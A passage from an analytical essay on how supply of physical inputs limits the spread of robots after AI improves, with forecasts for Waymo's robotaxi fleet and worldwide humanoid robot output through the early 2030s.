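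The next table applies their assumptions to ten doublings, from one million capable robots to about a billion. The last row reflects a point they conceded to readers. The estimates assume that robots put all their output into making more robots, but people today reinvest only about 20% of what they produce. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long.

| First doubling | Growth rate doubles after each doubling | After every 3 doublings | After every 5 doublings |
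|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| 5 years (a fifth reinvested) | 10 years | 27 years | 38 years |

Whether the first doubling takes "about a year" or "a few years" therefore matters as much as any of the paper's claims about later stages.

### Too fast or too slow?

Readers who thought the essay predicted growth that was too fast mostly pointed to energy and materials. A solar-powered factory that copies itself has to collect enough energy to make the next factory's panels. One reader cited a review that found solar panels take one to four years to produce the energy used to make them. With present technology, that makes doubling times much below a year implausible for a solar-powered system. Another reader answered that some plants double in days, so physics allows much faster doubling. That is a good reason not to treat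 a year as a permanent limit, but someone would first have to invent better panels.

One reader also objected to the first stage. Steel and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would not make them produce ten times as much. The reader thought a tenfold gain was possible only if factories switched to more valuable products, such as robots. The objection seems right, and it means that even AI-directed workers would need more mines, furnaces and machine tools.

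Other readers thought the essay's forecast too slow, because it assumes AI only about as good as the best people. A superintelligent system might learn ten times as much from each robot a factory makes, and so reach a given growth rate with a tenth as many robots. The essay treats a one-time gain of this kind as plausible. It also accepts that engineers might outdo evolution, so the breeding speed of fruit flies is not a firm upper limit. Some readers expected AI to skip ordinary robots and design living machines or nanotechnology in a laboratory. If that worked, most of the constraints on factories and parts would disappear, but it depends on inventions that nobody has shown to be feasible.

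In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine similar objections to the idea that AI could greatly speed up growth across the whole economy, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted.

A common reply to worries about bottlenecks is that AI would not have to automate everything. Holden Karnofsky argues on the blog Cold Takes that better computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots might be enough to start a feedback loop, perhaps with space probes to expand it. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, thought it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee pointed out that many tasks throughout the economy still require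 people. A mine in Chile may need a person on site for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, as may thousands of other sites.

Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Lee's opponent in the debate, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a very capable AI could also learn by trial and error. Cotra's reply is stronger for chip plants, where profits are large, than for the many small suppliers that make valves or bearings.

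### A billion robots a year from car factories

Todd, who estimated how fast robot costs could fall, also calculated how many robots the car industry could make if it converted its factories:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot × 50% = about 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for losses in converting the factories. Todd rounds the result to a billion robots a year and suggests that manufacturers might reach it in under five years. He expects enough demand for that many, because a $10,000 robot that worked nonstop for three years would cost 40 cents an hour. The AI to control it might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects better algorithms to make that cost negligible within six years.

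Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is steel that a press can shape in seconds, while a humanoid contains dozens of precise joints. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need six billion reducers, 2,000 times current output. To reach that in five years, suppliers would have to double production about every five and a half months. Even the largest increase that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a demand shock would support only about 15 million humanoids a year.

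Batteries are less of a problem. A billion robots with the 2.3 kWh pack of a Figure 03 would need more than the 2 billion kWh that Denain and Rivière give as annual world production, but converting electric-car plants would free many batteries, because one car's battery can supply 28 robots. Converting car plants would help less with precision reducers, since ordinary cars contain few parts that could replace them.

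One of Todd's readers made a related objection, that a car factory depends on layers of suppliers and that complex jointed machines are still built by hand. He expected scaling up to take 20 years. His claim about hand-building looks out of date, since manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, but his claim about suppliers fits the evidence on reducers. Todd says that scaling up would probably take much longer if car factories could not be converted. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually, and Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times faster.

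### Are the robots good enough?

Todd, Davidson and Hadshar all assume that the robots can do the work. At present, most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, and suppliers could already provide parts for far more humanoids than manufacturers build. The unstated assumption that operators use all their physical inputs is therefore false for humanoids, and more factories would mostly produce more robots for research and marketing.

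Better AI would change this only if software is what limits the robots. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. Lee thinks robots' bodies also fall short, because human hands have a far better sense of touch and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying.

Remote control can help separate the two explanations. If a person can do a job by steering a robot remotely, the robot's body is adequate for that job and its software is lacking. People have already steered two-armed robots through cooking and laundry, which supports Cotra's view for light work done slowly. But a short demonstration cannot show whether the joints would last through a year of factory shifts, so it doesn't answer Lee's point about durability.

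Lee uses Starship's delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries meals along pavements at four miles an hour, as an example of a machine that works but has spread slowly. He saw it working well at George Mason University and expected such robots to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that a combination of engineering work, repair labour and thin profits slowed them, an explanation closer to the infrastructure claim than to a shortage of intelligence.

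Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to maintain and expand themselves, along with the mines and factories they depend on, without any human labour. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years just to go from a humanoid robot that matches people to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

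### Slow organizations

A different view is that social and organizational change sets the pace, rather than AI or infrastructure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. Their essay announces a new research organization built around this view, so they have a stake in it.

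*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners waited decades for the main benefits of electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. A warehouse owner who installs robots has much the same problem.

Some of the evidence on robots fits this view. Most operators in L.E.K.'s warehouse survey said automation paid for itself in under two years, yet most buildings still had little of it. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But Waymo's organization seems to have been ready for more cars in early 2025, and a shortage of finished cars probably held it back.

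Slow organizations and slow infrastructure are also harder to separate than either side suggests. Concrete sets at the same speed in China and the West, so much of the difference in how long factories take to build must come from permits, contractors and suppliers. An operator that waits three years for a depot is waiting partly for cables and transformers and partly for somebody to approve a plan.

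Kapoor and colleagues argue that identifying a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster. California's deadlines for connecting customers to the grid are an attempt to shorten the comparable delay for depots.

New organizations could also avoid some of the delay. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay suggested that a government could set aside a zone where AI would run a complete chain of new factories instead of converting old ones. Such a zone would still need land, power, machine tools and political support. Waymo and Tesla have taken years to roll out robotaxis, even though they had no old taxi business to protect.

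### Which premises survive

The table gives a judgement on each premise, counting from the moment when AI becomes good enough for most driving or manual work.

| Premise | First two years | Two to ten years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need physical inputs | True, but operators can get more work from each machine | True | True |
| Nobody can copy the inputs like software | True | True | Weaker if robots build robots |
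| Supply depends on construction, tooling and permits | True | True, but money and new rules can raise the speed | True, but the speed could be very high |
| Better AI does not speed up supply much | Probably true | Doubtful | Probably false |
| Operators already use all their inputs (unstated) | False for humanoids and private Teslas, sometimes true for Waymo | Probably true | Unknown |

Better AI probably can't speed up supply much in the first two years because there would be too few robots to help. Even if all of the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 could work around the clock as well as skilled people, they would replace only about 48,000 workers in a manufacturing workforce of tens of millions. Denain and Rivière also expect robots to speed up their own production only after the first few waves.

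Between two and ten years, the outcome depends on the length of the first doubling, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate at one to a few years. In that period the strong form of the claim is most likely to be right about humanoids, because buyers would want far more of them than factories could make. It would stop being right once robots could run the machines that grind gears and screws, which are among the parts that would run out first.

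## Forecasting deployment when physical inputs are limited

How fast machines spread after AI improves depends on how quickly suppliers, utilities and builders can respond. A forecaster can estimate this by applying the minimum formula to each year in turn:

1. List the inputs, including software and permits, and express each as the number of machines it can support.
2. For each input, start with the capacity that exists today. Add only the capacity that somebody has ordered early enough to arrive by the forecast date, and subtract whatever will wear out.
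3. Take the smallest number as the forecast for that year.
4. Assume that operators spend most of the next year's money on whatever ran short, update the numbers and repeat.

Many robotaxi forecasts of the 2010s went wrong at the first step, because they left out software that was not ready. The second step matters most over short periods. A depot that needs a new grid circuit takes about three years, so one that nobody had started by the end of 2024 won't charge any cars in 2027.

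Uncertainty about physical inputs lowers the forecast. Suppose chargers and cars are each equally likely to support 10,000 or 20,000 robotaxis. The average for each is 15,000, but the fleet reaches 20,000 only if both can support that many. If the two are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, and the expected fleet is 12,500. With six or seven uncertain inputs, the expected fleet falls further below the average for each input, unless the inputs tend to turn out well or badly together.

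### Signs that appear before the machines do

Most physical inputs leave public evidence months or years before a machine starts work. The table shows how late an operator could start on each input and still use it by the end of 2027.

| Input | Lead time | Latest start | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot that needs a new circuit | About 3 years | Late 2024 | Zoning applications, utilities' reports on energization |
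| Depot with power available | About 1 year | Late 2026 | Building permits, megawatts connected |
| New city for Waymo | 7 to 14 months recently | Late 2026 to May 2027 | Test cars with drivers |
| Approval for new territory in California | 6 weeks to 8 months after filing | Spring 2027 to be safe | Filings with the Public Utilities Commission |
| Robot factory in China | 6 to 12 months | Early 2027 | Groundbreakings |
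| Robot factory in the West | 2 years or more | Late 2025 | Groundbreakings, orders for grinding machines |

The number of robotaxis a depot can support is easy to estimate from the capacity of its power connection. One megawatt supports roughly 110 to 160 robotaxis if each drives 200 miles a day.

Import records can be a misleading early sign of deployment. By early August 2026, more than 3,200 Ojai vans had landed, but Waymo said only that "more than 100" were in service, according to Anderson. More entered service later. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars at one depot, the first time he had seen the vans outnumber the older cars. Even so, a forecast that assumed vans would enter service within three months of landing would have predicted about three times as many as had joined the fleet by November.

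These signs are therefore better at ruling out growth than at predicting it. A city with no depot permits today will almost certainly have no new depot next summer, but a lack of cars or customers may still delay growth where a city has several permits.

### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

People who spoke to Semafor said Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo has not announced the plan, and it did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026). Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the extra cars would cost less than half of Waymo's $5 billion loan.

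Waymo looks unlikely to meet the first target. It had 4,488 cars in November, and it could claim 8,000 at the end of December only by counting vans that are not yet in service.

The second target can be tested against BCG's estimate of how fast fleets grow. Hagenmaier and colleagues find that after launching in a city, operators add only 250 to 300 cars there a year. At that rate, Waymo would need about 44 cities to go from 8,000 cars to 20,000 in one year, and it has 15. Starting from the November count, Waymo would have to add an average of about 1,000 cars per city, more than its whole Los Angeles fleet in September. Even Tampa and San Antonio would each need about 1,000 more cars, unless the biggest cities took far more.

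BCG's rate fits Waymo's record fairly well. Herger lists more than 300 cars in Austin about 18 months after service opened there, and 100 in Dallas after about six months, so both fleets grew by roughly 200 cars a year. Miami's grew faster, to more than 200 cars in under eight months. But BCG's rate describes a period when finished cars were sometimes scarce, so it doesn't measure how many cars a city can absorb. If Waymo has been short of cars, a larger supply could raise the rate.

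Waymo can also prepare territory faster than BCG's figures imply. BCG expects an operator to take at least three years to cover a third of its target area in a typical American city. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) lists San Diego among the cities Waymo was expanding in October, eight weeks after it opened there.

The next table applies the method to the end of 2027, with a cautious and a favourable case for each input.

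| Input | Cautious case | Cars | Favourable case | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Van imports stop at the end of 2026 and Hyundai supplies few cars | 8,600 | Imports continue or Hyundai fills the gap | Over 20,000 |
| Conversion | 275 cars a month, as in autumn 2026 | 8,100 | Mesa runs near its planned capacity | Over 20,000 |
| Depots | One new 4 MW depot in each of 15 cities | 12,700 | Two in each city | 21,000 |
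| Territory and riders | 1,000 more square miles, with as many cars per square mile as the Bay Area | 10,300 | The same area, with as many as Los Angeles | 21,300 |
| Smallest | | 8,100 | | About 20,000 |

The depot rows assume that each site can charge 550 cars. The last input starts from about 1,840 square miles, the total of the areas on Herger's list plus October's expansion. In September, Los Angeles had about 7.5 cars per square mile, the Bay Area about 3.6, and Phoenix 1.4. The table omits staff because Waymo's contractors could probably hire the few thousand workers they would need.

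Waymo can reach 20,000 cars only if all four favourable cases come true. As a cross-check, growth at BCG's rate in the present 15 cities would give Waymo about 9,000 cars at the end of 2027, or 10,600 if it also opened in a dozen more cities, on average halfway through the year. About 10,000 therefore seems the best single forecast, and anything from 8,000 to 14,000 would be unsurprising. Growth to 10,000 would still be Waymo's largest annual increase so far.

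Waymo has a strong reason to try. BCG estimates that a robotaxi operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars across 10 to 15 cities to cover its operating costs. The plan would give Waymo about 20,000 cars in roughly that many cities. To get there, Waymo would have to double its fleet every six months, as it did in 2025 when the fleet was a third of its present size.

For the plan to work, Waymo has to raise its conversion rate to nearly 1,200 cars a month, find a supply of vehicles that Congress can't cut off and open about 30 depots. It also has to find riders. At 16 rides per car per day, 20,000 cars would provide 2.2 million rides a week, more than four times the present number. Several things would show during 2027 that it was falling behind:

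- A recall in late March that covered fewer than 6,000 cars would leave Waymo needing more than 1,500 a month for the rest of the year. On a steady path it would have about 9,300 by then.
- Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, but Herger notes that people have spotted very few. If they are still rare in the spring, Waymo will depend on the Chinese vans.
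- Depots due to open in 2027 should mostly have building permits by early in the year. If few do, extra cars will have nowhere to charge.
- If rides per car fall well below 16 a day as the fleet grows, Waymo will have more cars than it can keep busy, and a sensible operator would slow down.

### Robotaxi forecasts for 2030 and 2035

BCG expects 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide in 2035. Its base scenario has about 350,000 in the United States, 850,000 in China and 120,000 in Europe. Waymo, Pony AI, WeRide and Baidu together had roughly 11,000 in autumn 2026, so the world's fleet would have to double about every 18 months to reach the low figure and every 14 months to reach the high one. Pony AI and WeRide have been doubling every seven months, and Waymo every 23. Chinese growth could therefore slow by about half and still meet the forecast, but American growth would have to speed up.

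BCG's figure of 275 cars a year for one operator in one city is hard to reconcile with its forecast of 350,000 cars in the United States. At that rate, an operator would have about 2,500 cars in a city after nine years. Reaching 350,000 would take about 140 such fleets, for example three operators in each of 47 cities, all starting now. BCG expects expansion to speed up, and its forecast depends on this, but it doesn't say by how much. It also assumes that costs fall from $5–$10 per kilometre to about 80 cents by 2035, and that the share of Americans open to using robotaxis rises from about a third to 60% by around 2030. BCG warns that one major incident could delay expansion for years, as happened to Cruise.

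Goldman Sachs was more cautious, forecasting in 2025 that the United States would have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030. Waymo alone would have about 18,000 by then if it kept adding 275 a month, so the rest would have to come from faster growth at Waymo or from Tesla, Zoox and others. If Goldman Sachs and BCG are both right, the American fleet will grow tenfold between 2030 and 2035. If Waymo carries out its plan, Goldman Sachs's forecast will probably be too low.

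### Humanoid forecasts

Forecasts of humanoid output differ far more, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027*, published in July 2024, predicted shipments of 38,000 a year by 2030. Manufacturers passed its 2027 figure in 2025, when they built about 16,000 humanoids by Epoch AI's estimate. In 2026 Bank of America forecast 90,000 shipments that year and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026), which means shipments would double about every 13 months. The bank also expects the cost of the materials and parts in a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030.

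Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI calculate that if output of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, a figure they regard as highly speculative. Their main forecast uses a method similar to the one above. They assume that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that robots then become able to do most manual work. If output then grew at rates taken from wartime production, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

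Denain and Rivière then allow for lead times. Building new factories would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of rapid growth. Current expansion plans for precision reducers would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and an exceptional effort by suppliers would support 5 to 15 million. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simpler robots.

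| Forecast | Humanoids a year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2024 | 38,000 in 2030 | Large-scale use is still a few years away |
| Bank of America, 2026 | 1.2 million in 2030 | Costs fall by half |
| Epoch AI, trend alone | 75 million in 2031 | Output keeps doubling every six months |
| Epoch AI, with constraints | 1.5 to 10 million at the end of 2030 | Robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027 |

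Epoch AI's range starts close to Bank of America's figure, even though Epoch AI assumes a leap in ability that the bank's steady growth path does not show. That leap would have to come soon. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that manufacturers made more than 20,000 robots in 2025, but that buyers put only about 10% of them to work in real applications. Without the leap, demand would probably be the tightest limit on output, and Epoch AI's figures would be the most that could be produced.

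On 5 December 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that a company or government would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. They did not expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own until August 2032. They also expected Chinese manufacturers to ship 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. Only 11 to 31 people had answered each question, so one or two confident users could move the estimates a good deal.

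On a Metaculus question with 112 forecasters, the estimated chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Such a robot might still be too slow or fragile for paid work, so the forecast is weak evidence of how many robots companies will buy.

### From robots to hours of work

A forecast of robots is easier to compare with human work after converting it into hours:

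hours of labour a year = robots in use × hours each one works a year × output per hour compared with a person

If humanoid output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of Epoch AI's plausible range, manufacturers would build about 7.5 million robots in those three years. If each worked 16 hours a day for 350 days a year, as productively as a person, they would supply 42 billion hours of labour a year.

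Denain and Rivière say that billions of people do physical work. Two billion people each working 2,000 hours a year would supply 4 trillion hours, about a hundred times as many. The table compares several scenarios with that total.

| Scenario | Robots built | Hours a year | Share of manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 1.5 million a year at the end of 2030 | 1.9 million | 11 billion | 0.3% |
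| Epoch AI, 10 million a year at the end of 2030 | 7.5 million | 42 billion | 1% |
| The same, but one robot in ten works, at half a person's speed | 7.5 million | 2 billion | 0.05% |
| Trend alone, at the end of 2031 | 100 million | 560 billion | 14% |

Even on generous assumptions, humanoids would do about 1% of the world's manual work three years after they became able to do most of it. The first two rows are probably a little high, because factories would take much of 2028 to build and more of the robots would arrive late in 2030. Other machines would add to the total. Drones, for example, depend much less on purpose-built factories.

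The effect could be much larger where robots are concentrated. The 7.5 million robots would work as many hours as 21 million people, while American manufacturing employs about 13 million. If buyers put most of the robots into factories and warehouses in China and a few rich countries, some industries could change very quickly while farms and building sites elsewhere hardly changed.

AI that can do most computer-based work would face a different delay, because a company could start running extra copies within days if a data centre had room, but might take years to reorganise work around them. If humanoids did 1% of manual work at the end of 2030 and their number doubled every year, they would do half of it in mid-2036, more than eight years after the assumed leap in ability. If their number doubled every two years, they would do half in about 2042.

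Robots' abilities may also arrive later than those of office software, which would add to the delay from limited physical inputs. In mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* predicted August 2030. If that is about right, a leap at the end of 2027 is too early, and the 1% would come a few years later.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could affect manual work sooner by directing human workers than by controlling robots, because phones and cameras are already plentiful. An electrician who got good advice through a headset would finish more jobs in a day.
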